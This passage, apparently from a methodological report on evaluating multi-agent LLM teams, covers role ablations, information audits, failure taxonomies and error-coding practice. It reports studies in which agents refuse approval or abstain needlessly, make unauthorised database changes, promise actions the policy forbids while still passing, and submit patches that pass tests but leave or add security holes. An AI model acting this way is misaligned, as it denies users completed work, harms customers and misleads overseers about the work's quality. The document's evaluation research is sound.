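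Much of the larger drop may come from answer formats. On legal questions, the team designed for them scored 63.5%, and the same team with swapped roles averaged 48.3%. So and colleagues also tested complete teams from the other five domains on the legal questions. Four of these scored between 53% and 63%, but the fifth, designed for true-or-false questions, scored 0.6%. The five average 48.2%, almost the same as the swapped-role result. Without the true-or-false team, the average is 60.2%, about three points below the legal team. In one trace, an agent with the wrong role answered "True" to a multiple-choice question. A large drop after a swap can therefore come from answers in the wrong format rather than from lost expertise.

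A milder test replaces the chosen role with a random one from those written for the same system. *Learning What to Retain* (2026) describes software that picks a role and a model for each step. Picking the roles at random lowered its accuracy on a set of hard arithmetic problems by about two points.

### A team with and without its roles

Yang and colleagues' role ablation includes all four steps. Their team has a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer, which act in that order. One pass through all three is a cycle, and the team has up to six cycles per problem. When the Reviewer approves an answer, the system submits it to an evaluator, a language model that has the correct answer. The evaluator passes the answer, which ends the run, or fails it and writes a hint. If the Reviewer does not approve the answer, the team starts another cycle without learning whether it was right.

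The researchers ran gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-120b on 1,600 problems from Omni-MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and on 574 college science problems from SciBench. They ran Llama-3.3-70B on 400 of the Omni-MATH problems. Each run used the same model for all three agents.

In the role-free version, each agent's prompt describes it only as one of three agents working on the problem together, and includes an instruction to give its current best answer. The third agent still decides when to submit.

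To check whether the agents divided the work, Yang and colleagues counted the first cycles in which all three agents stated a final answer of their own. The results on Omni-MATH were:

| Model | All three agents answer, with roles | All three answer, without roles | First submitted answer correct, with roles | First answer correct, without roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31B | 0% | 97.6% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
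| gpt-oss-120b | 12.0% | 84.6% | 71.3% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 87.2% | 30.8% | 31.6% |

Most of the change came from the Planner, which stated a final answer in at most 18% of first cycles with roles and at least 89% without them. The Executor answered more than 90% of the time in both versions. The division of labour therefore depended mainly on one prohibition in the Planner's prompt.

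The role-free prompt's request for an answer accounts for some of this change, so the researchers looked for other signs. Without roles, the Planner's and Executor's messages shared far more numbers, which suggests that both were doing the same calculations. A separate model judged a sample of first cycles and found a division of labour in every cycle with roles, but in few or none without them. The share of first cycles in which all three agents stated an answer depends on what counts as stating one. Under the loosest definition, which includes any use of "therefore", the share was 33% to 89% with roles. It was higher without roles under every definition.

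So and colleagues propose a check that needs no judge. For each agent they calculate *R* = *S*₁ × (1 − *S*₂), where *S*₁ is the similarity between the agent's role prompt and its output, and *S*₂ is the average similarity between its output and the other agents' outputs. A high value means that the agent kept to its role and differed from the other agents. *R* had almost no correlation with accuracy. The team designed for legal questions scored 41.8% on science questions, slightly above the science team's 38.9%, although its *R* was only 22% of its value on legal questions. But *R* measures only wording, so a Planner that solved the whole problem in the language of a plan could still have a high *R*.

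In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the roles created a division of labour but did not improve the first submitted answer. Two of the three models did about equally well without the division, and the third, gpt-oss-120b, scored five points higher without it. On SciBench, scores with and without the division differed by no more than half a point. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that gpt-oss-120b gained because its answers vary from one attempt to the next, so three full solutions gave it more chances to be right.

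### Who decides when to submit

The two versions differed much more after a wrong first answer. Yang and colleagues define recovery as the share of wrong first answers that the team corrects in its final answer. For gemma-4 on Omni-MATH, recovery was 22.2% with roles and 60.9% without them. Final accuracy was 84.6% with roles and 92.1% without.

Recovery rates can mislead when two teams fail on different problems, because one team's failures may be easier to repair. The study therefore also compared the two gemma-4 teams on the 236 problems that both first got wrong. Of these, 89 were eventually solved only by the team without roles, and 4 only by the team with roles. The team without roles had the higher recovery rate in all five combinations of model and benchmark.

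The main reason seems to be the Reviewer's control over submissions. After a wrong first answer, the gemma-4 team with roles submitted 1.27 answers per problem, compared with 3.20 for the team without roles. In 84 of the 316 failed cases, the team with roles never submitted anything, so the system graded its last answer when the cycles ran out. A rule in the Reviewer's prompt forbade approval right after a failed submission, but it applied to only 19% of the refusals. In later cycles, when it could approve, the Reviewer still refused 75% of the time. The third agent in the team without roles refused 4% of the time.

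Yang and colleagues then kept every role prompt but submitted the team's answer after each cycle, whatever the Reviewer decided. They did this for gemma-4 on 400 Omni-MATH problems:

| Version | First answer correct | Recovery | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles, Reviewer decides | 77.3% | 19.8% (18 of 91) | 81.8% |
| Roles, every answer submitted | 76.8% | 61.3% (57 of 93) | 91.0% |
| No roles | 79.5% | 54.9% (45 of 82) | 90.8% |

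Recovery tripled while the role prompts stayed the same, so the roles themselves had not prevented the team from correcting its mistakes. The problem was one decision that the designers had given to the Reviewer. This experiment is therefore more informative than a plain comparison with and without roles, which would have suggested that specialisation is harmful.

The experiment doesn't rule out that roles affect how well a team uses feedback. When the researchers cut off each role-free run after as many verdicts as the team with roles had received, the pooled difference in recovery was 0.9 points in favour of roles, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +3.3. This comparison is coarse because neither team could recover if the team with roles received only one verdict, which was the case in most of gemma-4's pairs. The software had also sometimes graded an answer older than the team's final one.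 Correcting for this raised the difference to 2.9 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 5.4, so roles may help slightly when both teams receive equal feedback.

The result also depends on having an evaluator that knows the correct answer. Submitting answers frequently doesn't lower accuracy when every wrong answer brings a hint and a right one ends the run. In live customer service, a team usually can't test an answer on the customer, so a strict Reviewer may be worth having.

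Most of these findings are exploratory. The researchers registered five analyses before collecting data, but those mainly concerned an enforced message format. They added the role-free team with feedback later, and although they wrote down its design and main analysis before running it, they label its results exploratory. The forced-submission test is also exploratory, and they ran it only once, with one model. They devised the comparison at equal numbers of verdicts after seeing the data. A second run of the role-free gemma-4 team gave a similar recovery rate on Omni-MATH (58.6%), but on SciBench the *p*-value for the difference in recovery rose from 0.013 to 0.052.

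### What information each prompt carries

A small change to this experiment would have reversed its conclusion. In the team with roles, each agent receives the evaluator's verdict and hint through a slot in its role prompt. It is easy to delete that slot when replacing the role prompts with a short general one. Yang and colleagues deliberately built a version without the slot.

Roles were not essential for recovery, because the role-free gemma-4 team recovered from 60.9% of its wrong first answers when its general prompt included the verdict and hint. Without this feedback, it recovered from only 5.1%, and in 84.5% of the failed runs it kept the same answer throughout. The team with roles recovered from 22.2%. On the 237 problems that both this team and the role-free team without feedback first got wrong, 37 were correct in the end only with roles and 3 only without them. Comparing only these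 two teams would have made roles seem essential.

The caps on calls and cycles were the same in all versions, so a check of the budget would not have revealed the problem. The researchers therefore recommend an information audit, which lists what each prompt receives while the system runs. For their three main versions, it looks like this:

| What the agents receive | Roles | No roles | No roles, no feedback |
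|---|---|---|---|
| Separate duties and prohibitions | Yes | No | No |
| Earlier messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Verdict and hint after a wrong answer | Yes, in each role prompt | Yes, in the shared history | No |
| Request for a current answer from every agent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Third agent's power to hold back an answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Extra rules about when to approve | Yes | No | No |

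The comparison between the first two columns is fair on feedback, but the request for an answer, the position of the feedback and the extra approval rules change along with the roles. The researchers disclose all three of these other changes.

Role prompts can also contain instructions unrelated to specialisation, which an ablation may remove by accident. *Roles with Rails* (Ge and Guo, 2026) lists five obligations for a set of roles: covering the necessary expertise, exchanging messages in compatible formats, checking the work, producing one final answer, and giving that answer in the form the scoring program expects. If a general prompt omits the answer format, the team may fail for reasons unrelated to specialisation.

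An audit of a role ablation can follow these steps:

1. For every agent in every version, list the task material, instructions, tools, messages, outside feedback and answer format that it receives.
2. Record which agent can submit an answer, ask for another attempt or end the run.
3. Restore anything that disappeared along with the role text. If something has to differ, report it as part of the change.
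4. After the runs, count how often each version received feedback, because equal access can lead to unequal use.
5. Read a sample of the feedback to make sure that it doesn't give away the answer.

Yang and colleagues found the correct answer word for word in at most 2.3% of the evaluator's failing verdicts. Excluding the gemma-4 runs that contained such a hint barely changed recovery on Omni-MATH, which was 21.2% with roles and 59.9% without. They did not check for hints that gave away part of an answer.

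### Runs that never finish

Yang and colleagues also made a version with stricter roles. The Planner's form had no field for an answer, the Executor saw the problem and the plan but not the rest of the conversation, and the Reviewer could only accept or criticise the Executor's answer. If an agent's output broke the format, the agent had to write it again. After too many failed attempts, the run ended without a result.

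This happened in 8.0% of runs with gemma-4, 9.9% with gpt-oss-120b and 17.0% with Llama-3.3. In every other version, at most 2.5% of runs were unfinished. The treatment of these runs decides whether the format seems to help. The table gives the change in final accuracy relative to ordinary role prompts, in percentage points:

| Model | Unfinished runs count as wrong | Unfinished runs left out |
|---|---|---|
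| gemma-4-31B | −2.25 | +1.90 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.50 | +3.61 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.75 | +4.53 |

Before collecting the data, the researchers committed to counting unfinished runs as wrong. Under that rule, the only statistically significant change is gemma-4's loss. If unfinished runs are left out instead, all three models show a significant gain.

The gains in the second column are an example of survivorship bias, the error of judging a group only by the members that got through. The published rates for gemma-4 allow a rough reconstruction of the counts. About 128 of the 1,600 runs with the enforced format did not finish. On the other 1,472 problems, the enforced team solved about 28 more than the team with ordinary role prompts. But the ordinary team solved about 64 of the 128 unfinished problems, so the enforced team solved about 36 fewer overall, which is the loss of 2.25 points. Those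 128 problems also seem to have been harder than average, since the ordinary team solved only about half of them but 85% of the full set.

The reasons for unfinished runs matter too. Yang and colleagues stopped an early version of the experiment after 121 runs because 74% of the rejected outputs had reached the token limit. A message that is cut off is accepted with ordinary prompts but rejected with the enforced format, so if they had continued, they would have blamed the roles for failures caused by the low limit. They doubled the limit and discarded the early runs.

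A report on a role ablation should give the number of unfinished runs for each version of the system and count them as failures in the main result. It can give accuracy among finished runs as a secondary figure, which is useful to a developer who thinks the crashes are easy to fix.

### Titles, procedures and tools

A role prompt may contain a job title, a procedure and access to a tool, and these can have very different effects. Orogat and colleagues tested them separately with a single agent that wrote machine-learning programs. Besides the titles and the expert procedure, they tried a tool that reports the types, distinct values and missing values in a dataset but gives no advice on method. The F1 scores on the four classification datasets were:

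| Dataset | No title | Best of four titles | Procedure, no title | Data tool, no title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiFi | 37.3 | 37.3 | 67.0 | 62.0 |
| EU-IT | 35.0 | 35.0 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| Yelp | 41.9 | 41.9 | 96.0 | 40.8 |
| Volkert | 65.3 | 65.8 | 94.6 | 64.6 |

The titles made almost no difference on any dataset. The procedure raised the score substantially on three datasets and slightly on EU-IT. The tool helped only on WiFi and lowered the score on EU-IT, where the researchers think it drew the model towards features it could not use. On a fifth dataset, where the program had to predict a number, the procedure did not reduce the error.

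The smaller differences are unreliable because the study ran each configuration only once and used an older model, GPT-4o mini. The near-perfect Yelp scores also need checking, because programs rarely predict star ratings so well unless the answers have leaked into their input. But the general pattern points to a risk in deleting role prompts from a team. If those prompts contain procedures, the ablation removes knowledge along with the division of labour.

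Another version of the team can separate the effect of the procedures from the effect of dividing them among agents. In this version, every agent receives all the procedures but isn't told who should carry out which. If this team does as well as the original, the procedures were useful but dividing them added nothing. If it does worse, the division may be helping, although the longer prompts could also be distracting the agents.

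### Removing a whole agent

Many papers remove one agent at a time instead of changing the roles. In *PublicAgent*, the orchestrator had to do the missing agent's work, and a language model compared the resulting reports with those of the full team. The test used 50 questions and five models. With the strongest model, the full team won 97.5% of the comparisons on average, and the paper concludes that specialisation is valuable even for strong models.

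But each removal took away a function along with a role. For example, only the analysis agent used the tool for running code. Unless the orchestrator was given that tool, the smaller team could no longer calculate anything from the data.

The results are less uniform than the conclusion suggests. With GPT-4o mini, the full team beat the team without an analysis agent in only 42% of the comparisons on factual consistency. The paper's count of 243 to 280 complete failures is also hard to interpret, because 50 questions and five models make only 250 runs per removed agent. It may be a count of the judge's comments, since a single run can receive several.

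*Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared removing an agent with other ways of measuring its importance. On PlanCraft, in teams with an orchestrator, removal made a few agents seem far more important than the rest, because the team could not work without them. Importance was spread much more evenly when the researchers kept every agent and replaced one agent's model.

Removing one agent at a time can also make useful agents look useless. On Workbench, two agents had the same role, so the team lost nothing when either one was missing. Removing both might still have hurt it. Lu and colleagues also tested a shortcut in which a language model predicts what would happen without a given agent. Researchers still have to run the smaller team, because the model's predictions on PlanCraft were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases. Usually the model had expected the smaller team to succeed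 when it actually failed.

To test specialisation, researchers should remove an agent and give its tools and instructions to one of the remaining agents. If the score does not fall, the team needs the function but not a separate agent to perform it. If the score falls, the separate agent was contributing something, but that could be its fresh context rather than its role.

### Teams that mix models

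When a team's agents run on different models, developers often argue that each model has its own strengths. Their usual evidence is that the models together solve more tasks than the best one does alone. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) shows why this is weak evidence. The paper looks at seven models that had each tried once to fix the same 500 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The best model fixed 76.8% of the bugs, while 86.8% were fixed by at least one of the seven, a gap of 10.0 points.

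Such a gap appears even when no model has any special strength. Suppose model A solves each task with probability 0.7 and model B with probability 0.6. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.88, which is 18 percentage points higher than A alone. But A is the better choice for every task, and running it twice gives 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91, so the gain comes from the second attempt rather than from model B.

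To find out how large a gap chance would produce, Shi and Assunção simulated models without specialities. In the simpler of their two simulations, model *m* solves bug *i* with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(*a*ₘ − *d*ᵢ)),

where *a*ₘ is the model's general ability and *d*ᵢ is the bug's difficulty. Every bug then ranks the models in the same order. The real gap was not significantly larger than the simulated ones, either with these seven models or with a larger set of 23.

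A real system also could not achieve this gap, because it depends on knowing afterwards which model succeeded. Shi and Assunção trained a router to choose a model for each new bug from the text of the bug report. It did 0.41 points better than always using the best model, with a 95% interval from −1.83 to +2.85. Passing every failed bug to one fixed second model gained 6.9 points, but that gain came from an extra attempt and assumed the system always knew when the first one had failed.

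Models do have some real specialities. In a separate set of repeated runs on 522 bugs, Shi and Assunção used half the runs to find cases where the generally weaker of two Llama models did better, and the other half to check whether the advantage recurred. It recurred in 44% of cases, against 19% expected by chance, but these cases involved only about 15 of the bugs. Both models were old, and the router used only simple features of the text, so newer models and better routers might gain more.

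For a team that mixes models, a useful test is to swap the models between roles and keep the prompts fixed. If model A plans and model B executes, the swapped version has B plan and A execute. Equal scores would give no reason to think either model suits its role. A random assignment is harder to interpret because it includes weak models. In *Learning What to Retain*, choosing models at random lowered scores on the hard arithmetic problems by 14.0 points. A version that always uses the strongest model would show how much of that loss was due to general ability.

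### Role ablation in the invented example

The travel company's team succeeded on only four more requests than a single agent given six attempts, and its roles might not be the cause of that lead. The developers therefore plan to test four changed versions of the team. All three agents use the same model, so swapping models between them would change nothing.

| Invented example: version | What changes | What it tests |
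|---|---|---|
| No roles | All three agents get one general prompt | Whether the written roles raise the score |
| Titles only | The agents keep their titles but lose their duties and procedures | Whether the titles matter |
| Shared procedures | Every agent gets all three sets of procedures, with no assignment of work | Whether the procedures help without the division |
| Fixed passes | The roles stay, but the team always makes two passes, whatever the Reviewer decides | Whether the Reviewer's power to send work back matters |

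In every version, the agents act in the same order and have the same cap on calls. Each agent keeps its current database permissions, so the test covers only the written roles. All the prompts include the fare rules, the company policy, the database error messages and the required format for the final answer. The third agent can approve the work or send it back, except in the version with fixed passes. The developers complete the information audit before the first run, and they count unfinished requests as unsolved.

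They also decide in advance how to check the division of labour. From the traces, they count the requests for which the first agent works out the complete solution in the first pass. The invented results are:

| Invented example: version | First agent works out the whole solution | Requests solved out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Team as built | 12 (6%) | 140 (70%) |
| No roles | 176 (88%) | 138 (69%) |
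| Titles only | 150 (75%) | 137 (68.5%) |
| Shared procedures | 168 (84%) | 141 (70.5%) |
| Fixed passes | 14 (7%) | 139 (69.5%) |

The role prompts divided the work, but the team solved only two more requests with them than without. A version with shared procedures and no division of work solved one more request than the original team. The developers have no evidence that dividing the work among a Planner, Executor and Reviewer caused the gain, although a test on 200 requests could have missed a small effect.

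## Deciding which failures to count

The travel company's developers have no evidence that the roles in their multi-agent team raise its score, but their claim about preventing failures has to be judged separately. So far they have checked only the team's runs for unauthorised changes to bookings. A fair comparison needs one list of failures that applies to both systems and covers everything that can go wrong, because a design that prevents one failure may cause another.

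### One list for both systems

Seven of the categories below describe errors in the work, and three describe how a run ended. A run can have both kinds, as when an agent follows a wrong plan until it exhausts its budget.

| Category | Definition |
|---|---|
| Wrong plan | The chosen steps could not complete the task, even without further mistakes |
| Wrong tool use | An agent calls the wrong tool, or the right tool with wrong inputs |
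| Lost context | An agent acts without a fact that it read earlier in the run |
| Contradiction | Two statements in the run conflict, and the work continues without settling which is right |
| Unsupported claim | An agent states as fact something that no source, tool result or calculation supports |
| Harmful or unauthorised action | The system changes something that the task or the policy does not allow |
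| Missed check | The system skips a required check, or passes work that the check should have stopped |
| Ending: early stop | The system stops with work left to do and budget to spare |
| Ending: exhausted budget | The system reaches its limit before it finishes |
| Ending: unfinished run | A crash, a timeout or malformed output ends the run without a result |

None of these definitions mentions a role, because a failure such as "the Reviewer approved a wrong answer" could only occur in a team. A missed check can happen in either system.

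Coordination failures need their own category because a single agent cannot have them. One agent may ignore another's message or leave out something the other needs, or two agents may make conflicting changes. These failures result from using a team, so they belong in the team's total. An error counts as lost context if the agent that made it had read the missing fact, and as a coordination failure if only another agent had read it. Some of the correct answers that disappeared between agents in Tran and Kiela's sequential team would count as coordination failures.

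Many coordination failures do no harm, so it helps to record what each one led to. In Yang and Shi's customer-service team, most of the orchestrator's database orders did not go through as issued. The system corrected the 13% that named a nonexistent tool and the 19% that used wrong argument names. The database agent refused or diverted 41% and reported back. Only 1.5% went through with a changed value, which is the outcome most likely to harm a customer.

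### The MAST taxonomy

The best-known list of team failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They developed the categories by reading about 150 traces, then used a language model to label more than 1,600 traces from seven team frameworks. MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups. Most of the modes can also occur in a single agent:

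| MAST group | Modes a single agent can also have | Modes that need a team |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop | Disobeying an assigned role |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; acting against its own reasoning | Withholding information from another agent; ignoring another agent's input |
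| Task verification | Stopping too early; checking too little; checking wrongly | None |

After discussing their disagreements and refining the definitions, human annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The language model's labels agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.77.

MAST is a good starting point, but it was made for teams of agents and does not suit a comparison with a single agent. It counts an agent acting against its own reasoning as "inter-agent misalignment", although a single agent can make the same mistake. The total for that group therefore overstates the failures caused by coordination. MAST also has no separate mode for an unauthorised action, an unsupported claim or an exhausted budget. Researchers who use it should regroup the modes as in the table and add the missing ones.

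### Error rates by team design

Kim and colleagues used four categories of failure, three of which fit both kinds of system. A logical contradiction is a pair of conflicting statements, or a conclusion that conflicts with its own premises. Numerical drift is a calculated value that is off by more than 5%. Context omission is a failure to use something established earlier. The fourth category, coordination failure, applies only to multi-agent systems and includes misread messages and conflicting assignments.

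| Error | Single agent | Independent workers | Orchestrator | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical contradiction | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% | 11.5% |
| Numerical drift | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Context omission | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% |
| Coordination failure | Not possible | 0% | 1.8% | 3.2% |

The hybrid team had the highest rates of numerical drift (26.4%) and coordination failure (12.4%), so leaving coordination failures out of the count would have understated its failures the most.

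The orchestrator team made fewer errors of each of the three shared types, yet it solved almost exactly the same share of tasks as the single agent. Either these errors rarely decided the outcome, or other failures replaced them. The four categories can't show which, because none of them covers a wrong plan, an exhausted budget or an unfinished run.

The definition of an error can also greatly change the size of an effect. Kim and colleagues estimated from the text of the traces that errors grew 17.2-fold in the team of independent workers, relative to a single agent. But that team failed only about 1.2 times as many tasks.

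### A targeted count of one failure

Yang and Shi's study is a better model for testing a prevention claim because they preregistered the test, named the failure that extra agents should reduce, and worked out where it could happen.

Each task in the benchmark has a reference solution that lists the correct tool calls. On some tasks, the correct solution changes nothing in the database, so any change on those tasks is a wrongful write. The benchmark also labels which tools can change data, so software could count wrongful writes without a human or a language model judging them. The count excluded changes the simulated customer made. For the multi-agent team, it used the changes the database agent carried out, regardless of what the orchestrator had ordered.

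The main comparison covered 13 pairs of a model and a service domain: four for airlines, four for retail and five for telecom. Each task ran three times. A wrongful write was possible in 24 airline tasks, 3 retail tasks and 16 telecom tasks, which make up (4 × 24 + 4 × 3 + 5 × 16) × 3 = 564 of the 1,950 conversations per system. The single agent made a wrongful write in 9.8% of those 564 conversations, and the team in 7.6%.

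Yang and Shi then put every failed conversation into one class. If several classes applied, they used the first in this order: wrongful write, exhausted budget, inaction, other. Inaction means that the task required a database change and the system made none.

| Result | Single agent | Team | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task passed | 1,362 | 768 | −30.5 (−43.6 to −18.6) |
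| Wrongful write | 55 | 43 | −0.6 (−2.6 to +1.2) |
| Exhausted budget | 0 | 666 | +34.2 (+24.5 to +44.3) |
| Inaction | 126 | 268 | +7.3 (+3.7 to +11.8) |
| Other failure | 407 | 205 | −10.4 (−17.0 to −4.3) |

The change in wrongful writes was not detectable because the effect went in both directions. The team made fewer of them in five of the 13 pairs and more in another five. The number fell from 28 to 14 with GPT-5-nano on airline tasks but rose from 2 to 11 with Gemini 3 Flash on telecom tasks.

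These changes don't match how often each team consulted the policy advisor, the agent that was meant to know what the rules allowed. The GPT-5-nano team consulted it in only 17 of 150 airline conversations, while the Gemini 3 Flash team consulted it in all 150 telecom conversations. The advisor could give an opinion but not block a change. Yang and Shi outlined a version with a veto but did not test it.

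The team's 666 exhausted budgets probably lowered its count of wrongful writes, since a conversation that ends early leaves less time for one to occur. The single agent exhausted none because Yang and Shi set the team's limit high enough that none of the single agent's own conversations would have reached it.

A single agent can exhaust the same budget if it has to plan and review every turn. When Yang and Shi ran such an agent on three pairs, it exhausted the budget in 37, 39 and 64 of 150 conversations, compared with 35, 67 and 23 for the team. Exhausted budgets therefore belong on the shared list, not among the coordination failures.

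### When one failure replaces another

Displacement happens when a design reduces one kind of failure by turning it into another. In the GPT-5-nano airline conversations, the team made 14 fewer wrongful writes than the single agent but failed to act or exhausted its budget in 35 more cases. The two systems passed almost the same number of tasks, 64 for the single agent and 68 for the team.

A checking agent can cause displacement by being too strict. Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Context, Different Agents*, tested data-analysis agents with and without an orchestrator, specialists and a verifier. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to find out whether any metropolitan area had more reports of identity theft than of fraud. Alone, it answered correctly in four calls. In the team, the verifier rejected a table labelled "Fraud and Other" as evidence about fraud, and after 41 calls the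 team reported that nobody could determine the answer. On one benchmark, Astra's team abstained in this way on 15.5% of tasks.

A verifier can also be too lenient. For the three strongest models, the verifier approved 87% of the teams' wrong answers. These teams took 11 percentage points more of the benchmarks' expected steps, but their accuracy fell by 5 points. A study that counted only skipped steps would have found an improvement.

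Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, saw the same thing in debates. Adding a supervisor made groups switch between answers less often, but they failed as often as before. Going from three agents to seven reduced reasoning errors, but more groups overruled a minority that had the right answer.

Displacement isn't always bad, because some failures do less harm than others. If a travel company's agent fails to change a booking, staff can make the change later, but if it cancels one without authorisation, the customer may lose their flight. Researchers should report how often each failure occurs and state how much worse one is than the other, preferably before they see the results.

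### Failures that leave no visible sign

Some failures don't lower the score. The official score for airline tasks in Yang and Shi's study checks only the database and some required messages, so an agent can promise something the policy forbids and still pass. A language model that reread the passing conversations found a forbidden action or offer in 27 of the single agent's 415 passes and 17 of the team's 332. Including duties that an agent had apparently neglected raised the totals to 58 for the single agent and 57 for the team, but nobody checked those additional cases by hand.

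Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, looked for such silent failures in code repair. They gave 150 security tasks to four team frameworks and three single-agent ones, all running on GPT-4o mini, and obtained 1,030 usable traces. They counted a patch as a silent failure if it passed the functional tests but left or created a security hole. In one case, the original program built a system command from a user's input. The patch limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but still ran the command.

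Automatic security checks flagged 252 patches that had passed the tests, and a manual review confirmed that 170 of them were insecure. In 82 of these the agent left out a necessary protection, in 36 it added a weak one, and in 52 it introduced a new vulnerability. The true number may be higher, because nobody reviewed the patches that the automatic checks had not flagged.

The paper compares teams with single agents by each type's share of the failures. Dividing by the number of runs gives a different picture. The following rates use the planned 600 team runs and 450 single-agent runs, of which 20 in total produced no usable trace:

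| Silent failure | Share of teams' failures | Share of single agents' failures | Per 100 team runs | Per 100 single-agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection left out | 47.0% | 50.9% | 9.0 | 6.2 |
| Weak protection | 17.4% | 29.1% | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| New hole | 35.7% | 20.0% | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 19.2 | 12.2 |

Teams and single agents produce weak protections at almost the same rate per run. Weak protections make up a much smaller share of the teams' failures only because teams have more failures of other types. A comparison of systems should therefore always use rates per run. Even these rates don't isolate the effect of using a team, since the seven frameworks differ in many other ways. For example, two of the team frameworks also generate configuration files, and many of the new security holes were in those files.

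Bai and colleagues report that reviewing agents rarely flagged these problems. But the 170 include only problems that reached the final patch, so they leave out any that a reviewer caught and the team fixed. Reviewers let some problems through, but we can't tell from this finding what share they catch.

Errors are also common in runs that succeed. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) examined 1,828 team traces for implicit failures, local errors that do not decide the outcome by themselves. It found at least one in 140 of 258 successful runs (54.3%) and in 1,181 of 1,570 failed runs (75.2%). Failed tool calls and wrong actions made up almost half of these errors.

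They also recorded what happened after each error. The agent that made the mistake corrected it in 20.3% of cases and worked around it in another 14.3%. An orchestrator stepped in for 9.8%, and another working agent repaired only 1.4%. A further 17.6% carried through into later work, and the remaining 36.6% were trivial. In these systems, most recovery came from the agent that had made the mistake, and a single agent can recover the same way. Error counts should therefore include which agent repaired each error, so that a team is not credited with corrections that needed no second agent.

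The result can also depend on whether errors are counted per task or per token. Huang and colleagues tried a training method that rewards runs with fewer of these errors. In one team, errors rose from 4.57 to 5.46 per task but fell from 2.42 to 1.11 per 1,000 tokens. Error rates per token tend to favour teams because teams usually write more text than single agents.

### How many traces to read

A small sample of traces reveals the common failures but misses rare ones. Pitre and colleagues measured this with 3,211 failed debates, which they had sorted into six broad categories, 11 narrower ones and 26 detailed labels. They drew random samples of different sizes and counted how many labels appeared:

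| Failed runs in the sample | Detailed labels found |
|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% |
| 200 | 91.9% |
| 500 | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% |
| 3,211 | 100% |

Fifty runs were enough to find all the broad and narrower categories. But only 14 of the 3,211 runs contained a misread tool result, a rate of 0.44%. A failure that occurs at rate *p* has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of appearing at least once in a random sample of *n* runs. For a misread tool result, that chance is about 20% with 50 runs, 58% with 200 and 89% with 500.

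The last row is 100% by definition, because the full list contains only the failures found in these runs. Other failures may exist, and setting an upper limit on them takes a separate calculation. The study also covers only debates. Agents that edit files or change databases can fail in ways that a debate cannot, so 50 traces of such agents may not be enough to find even the broad categories of failure.

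For a comparison of two systems, 50 failed runs from each should be enough to test whether a list of failure categories works, but they are too few to show that a rare, dangerous failure is absent. It is better to search every run directly for such a failure, as Yang and Shi did with wrongful writes.

### Coding the traces

Coding a trace means reading it and assigning its errors to categories. For a fair comparison, researchers can follow these steps:

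1. Write the categories, definitions and borderline rules using separate trial runs, and fix them before the main comparison.
2. Put all the traces into one format and remove the agents' names, so that coders can't easily tell which system produced a trace.
3. Hide whether each run succeeded.
4. Have the coders record the first consequential error, which is the earliest one without which the run would probably have succeeded. Record other errors separately.
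5. Have two people code the same sample independently, and report how often they agree.
6. Code a random sample of successful runs as well as the failed ones.

Researchers can check a list of failure categories for gaps by asking people to describe what went wrong before showing them the categories. Pitre and colleagues did this with 200 failed debates, and 93.4% of the errors people described fitted one of the detailed labels.

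Coders will sometimes recognise a team from its messages, even when names are removed. Asking them to guess the system after each trace shows how well the blinding worked. If they usually guess correctly, the paper should report this.

Hiding the outcome matters because people who know that a run failed will look harder for a reason. Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91.2% of 500 successful debates. A language model labelled these debates without being given the outcome, but the instructions for labelling failed debates assumed a failure. Partly for this reason, the researchers interpret only large differences between successful and failed debates. Reasoning errors were equally common in both (35%), but agents kept a wrong interpretation of the question in 8% of successes and 60% of failures.

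Some of their other contrasts are partly circular. One category, failed recovery after disagreement, applies only when the agents did not reach a correct final answer, so it will be more common in failed runs whatever the agents do. Category definitions should refer only to what happens in the trace.

Percentage agreement between coders can look high by chance if one category is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

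κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each category. In Bai and colleagues' study, two people sorted 35 flagged patches into clear failures, partial failures and false alarms. They agreed on 28, so *p*ₒ is 0.800. Chance agreement was 0.454, which gives a kappa of 0.63. When they also had to agree on the type of failure, kappa was 0.71. With only 35 cases, both values are rough.

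Two coders who agree may still have overlooked the same error. Huang and colleagues asked two people to check a language model's labels in 45 traces. Both accepted 64 of the 73 errors it had labelled. Between them they also found 21 that it had missed, though both had noticed only five of these. The model had found about three quarters of the errors in the sample if all 21 were real, and more than nine tenths if only those five were. Missed errors matter most when a paper claims that a failure never happened.

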